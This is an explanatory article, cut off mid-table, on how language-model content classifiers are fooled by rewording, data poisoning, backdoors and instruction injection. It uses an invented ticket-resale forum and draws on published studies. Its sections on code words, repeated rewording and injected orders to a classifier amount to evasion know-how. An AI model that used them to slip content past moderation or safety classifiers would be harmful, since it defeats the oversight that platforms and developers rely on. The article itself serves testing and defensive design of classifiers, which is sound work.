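# Rewording, Data Poisoning and Instruction Injection against Language-Model Content Classifiers

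## What a content classifier decides and where its decision can be changed

A content classifier assigns a text a policy label, such as allowed or banned. Online platforms use them to screen members' posts, and AI developers use them to check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. Older classifiers are word lists and small statistical models. Many newer ones are large language models, the same kind of software that runs chatbots, and can apply a written policy with definitions and exceptions.

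Someone can change a classifier's verdict in three ways without changing the policy or what it implies about the text. They can reword the text, corrupt the examples from which the classifier learns (data poisoning), or put instructions to the classifier inside the text it is judging (instruction injection). Rewording and poisoning are old problems. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces research on evading spam filters back to 2004 and on poisoning them to 2008. Instruction injection requires a classifier that follows instructions, so it arrived with language models.

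### The score, the threshold and the two errors

Take a forum for concert-goers that bans the resale of event tickets. Its written policy is short:

> Members may not offer event tickets for resale. A post is an offer if its writer proposes to trade a ticket for money or goods, at any price. Members may post about tickets for any other reason.

One member writes a post that this policy bans:

> Two tickets for Saturday's concert, row F, £60 each. Message me if you want them.

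Another writes one that it permits:

> What time does the box office put tickets for Saturday's concert on sale?

Most classifiers first compute a score s(x) for the text x, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a violation is more likely. The operator picks a threshold t, and the system bans x if s(x) ≥ t and allows it otherwise. Suppose the ticket offer scores 0.81, the box-office question scores 0.22, and t is 0.5. The system then correctly bans the offer and allows the question.

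A false positive is a permitted post that the classifier bans, and a false negative is a banned post that it allows. For a fixed score function, changing t makes one error rarer and the other more common. At t = 0.2 the forum would catch more disguised offers but would also delete the box-office question. The right setting depends on which mistake is worse for the operator. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) choose t on a validation set (labelled examples held back from training) to meet a target for precision and recall, or for cost. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system in which the customer sends the threshold with each request, so two businesses can use different thresholds with the same model.

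Both errors presuppose a correct label, and supplying one is harder than the ticket example suggests. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared models with human annotators on posts from the social network Bluesky. The annotators marked several posts as safe that Bluesky had moderated. A comparison that used Bluesky's past decisions as the correct labels would have counted those annotations as errors.

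An attacker only has to move the score across the threshold. The ticket offer at 0.81 needs a drop of a little over 0.31, while an offer that starts at 0.52 needs hardly any change. Operators seldom publish t, so the attacker usually has to find the required drop by trial. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of four moderation models, criticizes the same lack of disclosure on behalf of ordinary users, because the list of banned categories can be public while the boundary between allowed and banned stays hidden.

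### Four kinds of classifier

Keyword rules came first. A keyword rule checks only whether listed words, phrases or character patterns occur in the text. A moderator writes the list, so no training is involved, and s(x) is 1 if a listed item occurs and 0 if none does. A forum that listed "sale" would ban the box-office question and allow the offer, which never uses the word.

Small trained text classifiers also read only the text, but they learn how to score it from labelled examples. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which people label thousands of safe and unsafe texts under a policy, and training finds what the unsafe ones have in common and how they differ from the rest. The classifier never receives the policy. In effect, it enforces whatever happened to separate banned from allowed posts in those examples, whether or not the policy mentions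 it. The best-known case is probably Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

Small classifiers remain useful despite the closure of one service. They are fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that one trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-reading model.

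A guard model is a language model trained to label another model's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, was an early one. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe a current example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*. They built it by training a general model of about four billion parameters further on safety labels. It reads a user's prompt, along with any image and any answer from the chatbot, and returns a safe or unsafe verdict, with the violated categories on request. Its training data mixes examples labelled by people, public safety datasets, harmless documents and charts, and machine-written examples of rare violations. The harmless documents are meant to reduce false positives, but the model still wrongly flagged an average of 3% across three sets of innocuous images. Scanned documents and forms were the main problem,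 because they can look like someone's private data.

The newest kind is the prompted classifier, a general language model that receives a written policy and a text and returns a label. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as R = P(X, C), where the result R depends on the sample X and on a context C, which can hold instructions, criteria and worked examples. For the forum, X is the post and C holds the ticket policy. The forum does no training itself, because the model's developer trained it long before, mostly on general text. The forum sends the policy with each request, so a moderator who rewrites a rule in the morning can enforce it in the afternoon.

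How the moderator writes the policy measurably affects the classifier's decisions. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts: an instruction about the task and the form of the answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for violating and non-violating content, and a few short examples from near the boundary. The ticket policy above has a definition and a criterion but no examples, and the box-office question would be a good one to add. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that replacing bare label descriptions with detailed rules and reasons reliably reduced over-flagging on the Bluesky posts.

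Guard models and prompted classifiers are no longer clearly distinct. Nemotron 3.5 accepts a custom policy alongside its built-in categories, and gpt-oss-safeguard is a general model that OpenAI trained further to classify content. For security, the location of the policy matters more than which type of classifier a model is called. In a small trained classifier, the policy exists only as a pattern in the training data, so an attacker would target that data. In a prompted classifier, the policy is written in the prompt, a few lines from the untrusted text being classified.

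### One post from collection to action

Suppose the member with the two concert tickets posts the offer while the forum still relies on human moderators. A moderator removes it and records the text with the label "banned". This step is called collection, and on a large platform it is slow. At Meta, according to Liu and colleagues, policy makers first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers. The reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need further rounds of correction. A smaller operator might understandably use public datasets or members' reports instead.

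Next, the recorded pair joins thousands of others in a training set, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. A forum that uses a prompted classifier skips this step, but past decisions can still influence new ones. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a system that compares each new post with a library of earlier cases and classifies it by a vote among the closest matches. Moderators label the first cases by hand, and the operators then keep adding real ones from the live service. The library serves much the same purpose as a training set, and the people who post on the platform write its contents.

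Months later the member tries the same offer again, and this time software handles it. If the classifier is a language model, the system first assembles a prompt. Liu and colleagues write the prompt as a concatenation of instruction, policy and content. Their sample template has slots for the post and for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, most of which the member also wrote.

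The model then scores the prompt. *Policy Over Purpose* explains that Google's guard model ShieldGemma is asked whether the content violates the policy, and its score is computed from the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, with a threshold of 0.5. Liu and colleagues found that when a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, its scores bunch near 0 and 1, because the reasoning has usually determined the label by the time the model reaches it. Moving the threshold then changes few decisions, so they sampled several chains of reasoning and averaged the results.

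Finally, the forum acts on the decision. It can delete the offer, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Operators also chain classifiers. OpenAI runs small, fast ones first to pick out text in a domain of concern, and only that text goes on to the slower model that reads the policy. This saves a lot of computation, but a post that the small classifiers miss never reaches the better model.

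An attacker can reach this chain at three places, and at each of them can push in either direction.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | When it acts | How the ticket offer gets through | How the box-office question gets banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The wording of a post | After deployment, whenever someone posts | The seller makes the same offer in words that score below t | Someone hands another member a harmless wording that scores above t |
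| Data poisoning | Some training examples, perhaps also their labels | At collection or training; the error appears later | Resale offers enter the training data as "allowed" | Box-office questions enter the training data as "banned" |
| Instruction injection | Text that ends up in the model's prompt | At scoring | The post contains text that the model treats as an order to allow it | A reply that the system includes in the prompt contains an order to ban |

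Most attackers want a false negative, because they want to post something the policy forbids. Others want a false positive, the outcome in the last column. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, mentions that an attacker could get someone banned from a social network by tricking them into posting text that sets off an abuse filter. One of the earliest poisoning attacks also aimed at false positives. NIST describes how researchers wrote spam emails full of words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those emails learned to associate the ordinary words with spam and blocked legitimate mail. The goal of such an attack is to make the filter so annoying that its owner switches it off.

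The three attacks also require different kinds of access. Rewording requires only an account. A forum member sees only whether a post appears, which is the hardest setting NIST lists for this kind of attack, though an attacker who can keep trying and adjusting (an adaptive attacker) learns something from each refusal. Poisoning requires access to the training data. If a forum took its labels from members' reports, anyone willing to file false reports would have that access. An attacker who can submit posts but can't control their labels has a harder job, which NIST treats separately as clean-label poisoning. A backdoor is a learned error that appears only when a chosen feature is present in the input. To use one, the attacker has to plant the feature in the training data and later put it in a post.

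Injection works only on a classifier that takes instructions, so it does not affect a keyword rule or a small trained classifier. According to NIST, injection is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The recommended layout for gpt-oss-safeguard puts the policy in one message and the post in another, but the model processes both as one sequence, and only its training makes it treat the post as material to judge.

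### When an attack counts as a success

From here on, the attack success rate is the share of texts labeled correctly before the attack that the classifier labels wrongly after it. The rate excludes texts that were already mislabeled, so the classifier's ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 resale offers through the forum's classifier, which catches 800 and misses 200. The tester then rewords all of them, and the classifier misses 500, made up of the original 200 and 300 new ones. The attack success rate is 300 out of 800, or 37.5%. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) defines the rate as all errors divided by all altered texts, which gives 50% if the tester keeps the 200 original misses in the pool. Counted that way, an attacker who changed nothing would have a 90% success rate against a classifier that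 already misses 900 of the offers.

*TextDecepter* (2020) avoids the problem in another way, by subtracting accuracy after the attack from accuracy before it. Here that is 80% minus 50%, or 30 percentage points. Dividing those 30 points by the original 80% recovers the 37.5%, provided that the rewording doesn't accidentally repair any of the old misses. So one and the same attack can appear in three papers as 30, 37.5 and 50, and a reader who compares published rates has to check the denominator first. *TCAB* reports that attacks fooled three widely used language models between 61% and 66% of the time, but it counts attack attempts, so a text that faced several methods enters the figure several times. (The label flip rate, which belongs to rewording, asks instead whether at least one rewording of a text changes its label.)

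The altered text must also still deserve its original label. If the seller changes "£60 each" to "free to a good home", the post gets through, as it should, because it no longer offers a resale. This condition removes much of the apparent success in at least one experiment. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed individual words to try to fool a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative. They succeeded on 86% of the altered texts when any change was permitted, but on only 49% when they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural.

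In a poisoning attack, the attacker may never touch the text that the classifier gets wrong, so "before" in the definition has to refer to a classifier trained without the attacker's examples. For a backdoor, it refers to the same post without the trigger. A tester also has to run one test starting from banned posts and another starting from permitted ones, and report the results separately, because the rate at which the classifier allows banned offers doesn't measure how often it deletes permitted questions.

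## Why keyword rules cannot follow meaning

A careful moderator can write a better word list, but no list can fully enforce the ticket policy. The argument has three premises.

1. A keyword rule's verdict depends only on which listed strings occur in a post.
2. People can express most meanings without using any given string.
3. The strings that occur in banned posts also occur in permitted ones.

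Changing the length of the list is like moving the threshold t, in that one error falls as the other rises. When a moderator adds a word, the list also bans every post that contains it. Some of the newly banned posts break the policy, so false negatives fall. Others don't, by the third premise, so false positives rise. Deleting a word has the opposite effects. By the second premise, some sellers avoid each new word and still get through, which gives the moderator a reason to add another.

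### Six posts and one list

In the previous section, a forum that listed "sale" as a banned word blocked the box-office question. Suppose its moderator replaces "sale" with "selling", "for sale" and "£". The new list allows the question and blocks the original offer, but it misclassifies other posts.

| Post | Correct label | Verdict of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets for Saturday's concert, row F, £60 each. Message me if you want them. | Ban | Ban |
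| I've got a spare pair for Saturday, row F, sixty each. | Ban | Allow |
| Someone sent me this: "Two tickets for Saturday's concert, row F, £60 each. Message me if you want them." Is that allowed here? | Allow | Ban |
| I'm not selling my ticket, so please stop asking. | Allow | Ban |
| Of course, total stranger, my front-row ticket is yours for £2. | Allow | Ban |
| Two umbrellas for Saturday, sixty each. | Ban | Allow |

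The quotation is the clearest test of the first premise. It contains the whole offer, so any listed word or phrase that catches the offer also catches the post from the member asking about it, and a longer list can't separate the two posts.

Real filters also have exceptions and combinations of rules, but an exception is only another test for a string, and sellers can pass it as easily as anyone else. If a moderator exempted posts that contain "not selling", the filter would let through "I'm not selling these to make a profit, £60 each is what I paid", which is an offer under the forum's policy because the policy bans resale at any price. If the filter ignored anything inside quotation marks, a seller who noticed could put the offer in quotation marks.

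Irony is harder still, because it may leave no trace in the wording at all. Readers recognise the £2 ticket as a joke from the absurd price and the tone. (Some won't, and a language model might not either, but a keyword rule has no way even to try.)

As an example of the second premise, suppose regular members have started calling resale tickets "umbrellas". Once the moderator finds out and lists the word, the rule bans people who post about an umbrella they left at the venue, and the sellers switch to another code word. The sellers could also keep the listed word but change its spelling, although converting text to a standard form reverses some of these changes.

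Real harmful text can often evade keyword rules without coded language. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, includes the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slur or profanity, and every word in it is common in permitted discussion of education. A keyword list could catch it only by banning words that teachers and parents use every day. The difficulty isn't confined to keyword lists, since one of the three language models in that example let the statement through.

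### The price of a longer list

In a hypothetical example, a forum receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the policy and 99,000 don't. The moderator tries a short keyword list and then a longer one.

| | Short list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Banned posts caught | 600 | 800 |
| Banned posts missed | 400 | 200 |
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 495 | 2,970 |
| Precision | 55% | 21% |
| All errors | 895 | 3,170 |

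Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the policy, so for the short list it is 600 / (600 + 495), or 55%. Recall, the share of banned posts that the list catches, rises from 60% to 80% with the longer list. The longer list catches 200 more banned posts but also wrongly flags 2,475 more allowed ones, or about 12 for each additional catch. In total, it makes more than three times as many errors as a filter that flags nothing, which would make only 1,000, all of them misses.

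Precision falls this far because permitted posts are so common. The longer list flags only 3% of them, but 3% of 99,000 is 2,970. If half of the 100,000 posts broke the policy, the same list would catch 40,000 of them, wrongly flag 1,500 permitted posts and reach a precision of 96%. A vendor who tests the list on a balanced sample can truthfully report 96% precision to a forum where four out of five of the posts it flags will be permitted ones.

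The example shows what happens when a moderator adds words to a list. A moderator can also replace a bad entry with a better one and reduce both kinds of error, so a long list isn't always worse than a short one. These easy gains run out once the obvious phrases are on the list.

Some operators knowingly accept false positives. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a block list of websites built partly by counting how many of a site's pages contain unwanted expressions. Its compilers set the cut-offs by hand and favoured recall over precision, to reduce harmful behaviour in models trained on the corpus. They acknowledge that the list therefore includes many harmless sites.

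### What the C4 blocklist removed

The best-documented case of harm to permitted text comes from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers took a snapshot of the web from April 2019 and removed every document containing any word on a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false positive there does very little harm because users can still type the word themselves, but in C4 it removed the whole document.

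In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist and found that the blocklist had reduced it from 395 million documents to 365 million. They then grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic. Although the blocklist was aimed at obscenity, only 31% of these documents fell under largely sexual topics. The rest included clusters on medicine, science, law and politics, though some of those documents may well have been offensive.

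The losses were also uneven across dialects. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the dialect of each document. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so its estimates for web pages are rough, and the removal rates count harmful and harmless documents together. Still, rough estimates alone are unlikely to explain the nearly sevenfold gap between African American and White-aligned English. One likely cause is that the blocklist did not distinguish reclaimed slurs from insults, even though a word's force depends on who uses it.

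The blocklist was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the removed documents by hand and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. These included discussions of same-sex marriage. The list's users presumably wanted to remove the rest, which was most of the sample. Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to filter web text.

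A different word list can remove far less than C4's and still match harmless phrases. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran the C4 list and a second list, drawn from a database of hate terms, on newer web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The C4 list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The hate-term list removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, but one of its five most frequent matches was "married to".

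Both lists removed proportionally more mentions of women than of men from the same background. Part of the gap reflects subject matter, since the occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested three trained classifiers, which also removed women's mentions at higher rates. The classifiers disagreed about what was harmful, and one flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged.

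### How a trained classifier turns into a word list

Replacing the keyword list with a trained classifier often helps, but training can reintroduce the same fault through shortcut learning. This happens when a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the correct label.

Suppose the forum trains a small classifier on 1,000 banned posts and 1,000 permitted ones (again, the numbers are invented). The "£" sign appears in 900 of the banned posts and 20 of the permitted ones. A classifier that checked only for "£" would label 1,880 of the 2,000 posts correctly, or 94%. Training adjusts the classifier to match the labels and has no separate way to indicate that the policy concerns offers rather than currency signs. Errors on the other 120 posts push the classifier somewhat towards learning other features, but most of the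 available improvement comes from detecting a single character.

The simplest kind of text classifier learns a weight for each word or symbol and scores a post by adding up the weights of those it contains. If the weight on "£" is large enough to push most posts past the threshold t by itself, the classifier is in effect a keyword rule with one entry. The forum may not find out for a long time, because a test on new posts from the same forum would contain the same pattern and again give a result of about 94%.

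A larger model can represent negation and quotation, but whether it uses them or still judges text by individual words depends on its training. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, write that toxicity classifiers built on more capable language models still rely too much on individual words and disproportionately flag comments that mention marginalised groups. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found the same fault in instruction-injection detectors, several of which scored below 60% on harmless sentences containing words common in attacks.

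Word cues can also influence a prompted classifier. The forum never trains it on labelled posts, but it has already learned from a great deal of text. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) studied a related task, in which a language model judges whether a passage answers a search query. The models tended to accept irrelevant passages that contained the query's words. In content moderation, *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) had models judge texts against three criteria separately. On one criterion, false positives dominated, which the paper interprets as an overreaction to surface-level signals.

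### HateCheck and its successors

To find a shortcut, a tester needs texts that the shortcut would label wrongly. HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) provides such texts for hate speech. It has 29 functional tests, each aimed at one ability, and 3,728 short English cases whose labels people have checked. Röttger and colleagues chose the abilities from earlier research and interviews with staff at civil society organisations. Some tests express hate in different ways, such as threats, slurs or questions. Others use much the same vocabulary without being hateful, for instance by negating a hateful statement or quoting one to condemn it. A classifier that relies on vocabulary will do well on the first kind and badly on the second.

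Their own trial exposed serious weaknesses in both research models and commercial products. Language models still make such errors when their prompts include a written definition of hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates for each test, averaged over several definitions. The models had the same problem with quotation as the forum. On replies that quote hate to oppose it, Llama-3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%, all far worse than chance.

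Mistral, however, also missed 39% of the hateful cases that contained slurs, which a word list would catch, so its errors can't all come from reacting to bad words. These models behave like keyword rules on some tests, but that is a poor general explanation of how they fail.

Later suites extend the design to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tests Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, using 13,579 cases on which native speakers agreed. Of the twelve models tested, OpenAI's o3 did best, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) between 80 and 89. Before any extra training, most of the models handled threats and slurs well, but they struggled with negation and did worst on counter-speech that quotes or refers to hate. Ng and colleagues attribute the counter-speech errors to a "spurious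 lexical shortcut". The scores are consistent with that explanation but do not quite establish it, because a model that recognised the quotation but classified any repetition of hate as hateful would make the same errors.

They then trained the nine open models further on labelled posts from social media. This narrowed several of the gaps but did not close them, and the effect varied by language. Google's Gemma gained nearly 6 points in Thai and lost 12 in Mandarin, where the tests came from an earlier Singaporean suite. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) instead trained a classifier on the functional tests in the original suite. The classifier partly overfitted to the suite, so its improvement carried over mostly to tests of the same class, and its performance on ordinary hate-speech data fell.

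HateCheck is still in use, and *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) audits four commercial language models with it. The faults it exposes can be fixed, though. XSTest, a test set for excessive caution in language models, includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A keyword rule that listed all the alarming words would flag every one of these prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flags 4.8% of the harmless prompts. That figure comes from Arbiter's developers, but Arbiter allows most of these prompts and still detects harmful ones, which no keyword list could do.

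### Where a keyword rule is the right tool

The second and third premises hold for most meanings and most strings, and the exceptions are useful. If a policy forbids links to a particular website, the string is the violation, and there is no deeper meaning to miss. If a ticket fraudster posts the same phone number under twenty accounts, that number will hardly ever occur in an innocent post. (It will occur in warnings about the fraudster, so even here quotation causes some false positives.)

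Lists of exact addresses are common for this reason. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) filters web text with the UT1 blocklist, which schools use to control internet access. The blocklist's adult section has about 3.7 million entries, and the maintainer updates the blocklist two or three times a week. Frequent updates matter because an exact list misses any address not yet on it.

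The other large advantage of keyword rules is speed, because a computer can check a post against thousands of strings almost instantly. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that checks each page's address against 4.6 million blocked domains, and scores the words in the address by severity, before any computationally intensive processing.

A keyword rule also gives the same post the same verdict every time. A moderator can tell a banned member which entry caused the ban, and delete that entry if it was a mistake. Data poisoning and instruction injection don't work on a keyword rule, though someone who learns the listed keywords can reword a post to evade it.

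These advantages make a list a reasonable first stage, as long as a match sends the post to a better classifier or a person instead of deleting it. In the invented example, the longer list would pass on 3,770 posts out of 100,000, so the better classifier would read less than 4% of them. The 2,970 false matches would then take some computation to check, instead of deleting 2,970 members' posts. The longer list is better for this purpose, although it was much worse than the shorter one when it banned posts by itself.

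The 200 banned posts that the keyword rules miss would still get through, and the forum would have trouble noticing them. They are spread among 96,230 posts that matched no rule, so a moderator who read 1,000 of those at random would expect to find about two.

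## Rewording that keeps the meaning

A language model can recognise "sixty each" as a price, while a keyword rule that looks for "£" would miss it. The model should give the ticket offer the same label however the seller phrases it, but its score varies with the wording, sometimes enough to cross the threshold and change the label. To measure how often this happens, a tester needs pairs of texts that differ in wording but deserve the same label, and these are hard to make.

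### Same meaning, same label

Two texts are semantically equivalent if they mean the same thing. Strictly speaking, few wordings do, because they nearly always differ in tone, emphasis or some small detail. Testers therefore define equivalence relative to a task. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much language models' answers depend on the phrasing of a question. It counts a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. For a content classifier, the correct answer is the policy label. If y(x) is the correct label of a text x, a fair rewording x′ must keep the meaning of x and satisfy y(x′) = y(x).

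Neither condition guarantees the other. Suppose the concert forum also bans insults.

| Original | Changed to | Meaning | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tickets, row F, £60 each. | Two tickets, row F, sixty pounds each. | Kept | Ban, as before |
| Only an idiot would pay £60 for row F. | Nobody should pay £60 for row F. | Kept, minus the insult | Allow instead of ban |
| Two tickets, row F, £60 each. | Two tickets, row G, £60 each. | Changed | Ban, as before |
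| Two tickets, row F, £60 each. | Two tickets, row F, free to a good home. | Changed | Allow instead of ban |

A classifier ought to change its label in the second and fourth rows, and only the first row is a fair rewording.

Researchers produce the second kind of change on purpose, in a task called text detoxification. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) defines the task as removing toxic content while preserving the original meaning and fluency. Three native speakers checked *AraDetox* (2026), a dataset of Arabic posts that language models had softened. Depending on the model, 86% to 93% of the rewrites kept the meaning, and both families of models were good at removing the harmful language. If a tester ran those rewrites through an insult filter and counted every change from "banned" to "allowed" as an error, most of the supposed errors would be correct decisions.

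Softening the ticket seller's message, though, wouldn't change the correct label, because the resale rule covers what a writer proposes, however politely. A change of tone can change the correct label only when the policy covers how people say things.

### Five kinds of rewording

| Kind | The ticket offer afterwards | How the meaning can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Two tickets for Saturday's gig, row F, £60 apiece. | A near-synonym is stronger or weaker than the original word |
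| Full paraphrase | I've got a spare pair for Saturday, row F, sixty each. | The writer drops or adds a detail |
| Change of style | The holder of two row F seats for Saturday will accept £60 for each. | The new style makes the text politer, or turns it into a joke |
| Euphemism | Two umbrellas for Saturday, sixty each. | Readers who don't know the code take it literally |
| Translation | Deux billets pour samedi, rang F, 60 £ chacun. | The translator picks the wrong sense of a word |

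Real rewordings often combine several kinds of edit. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) recommends recording each edit and the words it affects, instead of only asking whether two texts mean the same thing. Testers can use these records to see which edits cause a classifier to fail.

Euphemism differs from the other kinds of rewording because its success depends on whether the audience understands it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) studies wording that people adopt to avoid automatic moderation, and treats it as a trade-off between being understood and being detected. If "umbrellas" is obscure enough to fool the moderator, it will also puzzle some potential buyers. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez included "veiled expressions" among the alterations they tried on 15 guard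 models.

Some variation in translation is legitimate. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of translations from Pali into English, separates valid variation from errors, and classes errors as minor or major by their consequence for the reader. A moderator could judge translated messages the same way. If a translation of the ticket offer left out the row number, that would be a minor error. Leaving out the price could be a major one, because the message might then read as a remark rather than an offer.

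### How people and models check a rewording

People disagree about whether borderline rewrites keep the original meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) told a language model to rewrite claims from scientific papers while preserving their meaning. Four language-technology researchers examined 282 of the rewrites and judged 81.8% consistent with the original. Their agreement was only 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same, and a measure less affected by this gave 0.71. The raters agreed that most rewrites kept the meaning but disagreed about which ones changed it. One sample rewrite adds "approximately" before an exact percentage, and I doubt that any rulebook would settle whether that changes the claim.

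The result also depends on what the raters are judging. *Brittlebench* used a model judge, and three experts labelled part of the material. The judge found that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. A judge checking only whether an exam question still has the same answer can ignore the word "approximately", which would matter to someone comparing two scientific claims.

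Because human checking is slow, most testers automate it. One method that takes little computation converts the original and reworded texts into lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which softens hateful posts, uses a language model to judge whether the meaning is preserved and compares its answer with such a similarity score. It counts any score above 0.70 as the same meaning. Similarity scores can miss small words that change the meaning. For example, "I'm selling my ticket" and "I'm not selling my ticket" have opposite meanings but share a topic and nearly all their words.

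A stricter method uses entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts are equivalent if each entails the other. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) accepted a paraphrase only if two separately trained models each gave entailment in both directions a probability above 0.8. Of 385 attempts, 175 failed with both models, 70 failed with just one, and 138 passed every check. The paraphrases that passed are probably the closest to the original, so a flip rate measured on them would understate what freer rewording can do. A lenient judge inflates the flip rate, because it accepts texts whose meaning has changed and whose label should change too.

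Even if a judge could perfectly tell whether a rewrite keeps its meaning, a tester would still need to check it against the policy to confirm that the correct label is the same. Models make mistakes in this check too. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge built on gpt-5-mini matched the human labels on 86.4% of 7,838 texts. It called 748 texts hateful that people had labelled harmless, and made the reverse mistake 270 times. A tester who used it to check rewritten posts would too often conclude that a harmless post still broke the rules.

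### Why a label flips

Training texts cover only a few of the ways to express each meaning. In the forum's invented training set, for example, most banned posts contained a "£" sign. Ordinary training doesn't require a classifier to give two phrasings of the same offer the same score, so the score of an unfamiliar phrasing depends on the features it shares with familiar ones.

When a classifier's score is near the threshold, a shift of a few hundredths is enough to change its decision. Wu and colleagues measured shifts of about this size in 11 models that judge whether a table or figure supports a claim. Rewriting the claims in a more cautious tone raised the average estimated probability of support in every model, by 0.02 to 0.09, while accuracy didn't drop significantly for most models. Some of that rise may be reasonable, since evidence supports "approximately 46.6%" a little more easily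 than "46.6%".

Average accuracy is a poor guide to an attacker's chances. Suppose each rewording of a banned post has a 5% chance of flipping the label, independently of the others. Across many posts, one rewording each would lower the detection rate by only 5%. But a seller can try again, and the chance that at least one of n rewordings succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

For n = 20, this is 1 − 0.358, or about 64%.

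How often repeated rewording succeeds depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose a rewording flips the classifier's label on 5% of posts on average. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance on every post, twenty attempts would flip 64% of posts. If half the posts never flipped and the other half flipped 10% of the time, the figure would be 44%. If the same 5% of posts flipped under every rewording and the rest never did, it would be only 5%. The average is the same in all three cases, so the tester has to count the posts that flip at least once, as the label flip rate does. That rate rises with the number of rewordings tried, so two published rates are comparable only if the testers used similar numbers of rewordings.

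Some evidence suggests that recent general models handle paraphrase well. Romanou and colleagues found that even the most damaging type of GPT-4o paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by only 0.4% on average. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7%. They caution that paraphrasing with a language model may standardise the wording and so make the questions easier. Defences that rewrite the input rely on the same effect. An attacker would instead look for unusual wording.

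*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five model families gave consistent moral verdicts on 9 or 10 out of 10 pairs of paraphrases. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish a very stable model from one that an attacker could usually defeat by trying many rewordings. A model that changed its verdict on 5% of rewordings would still score 9 or 10 about 91% of the time.

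### Flip rates in six guard models

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) of Qualcomm AI Research measured flips directly in small and large versions of three guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, responded to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for hate speech research. It then paraphrased its responses and judged which paraphrases had kept the meaning.

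Each guard model returned the probability that a response was safe, so a high score means "safe", the reverse of s(x) in the ticket examples. The threshold was 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses into three bins by score and calculated the label flip rate in each.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (between the two) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
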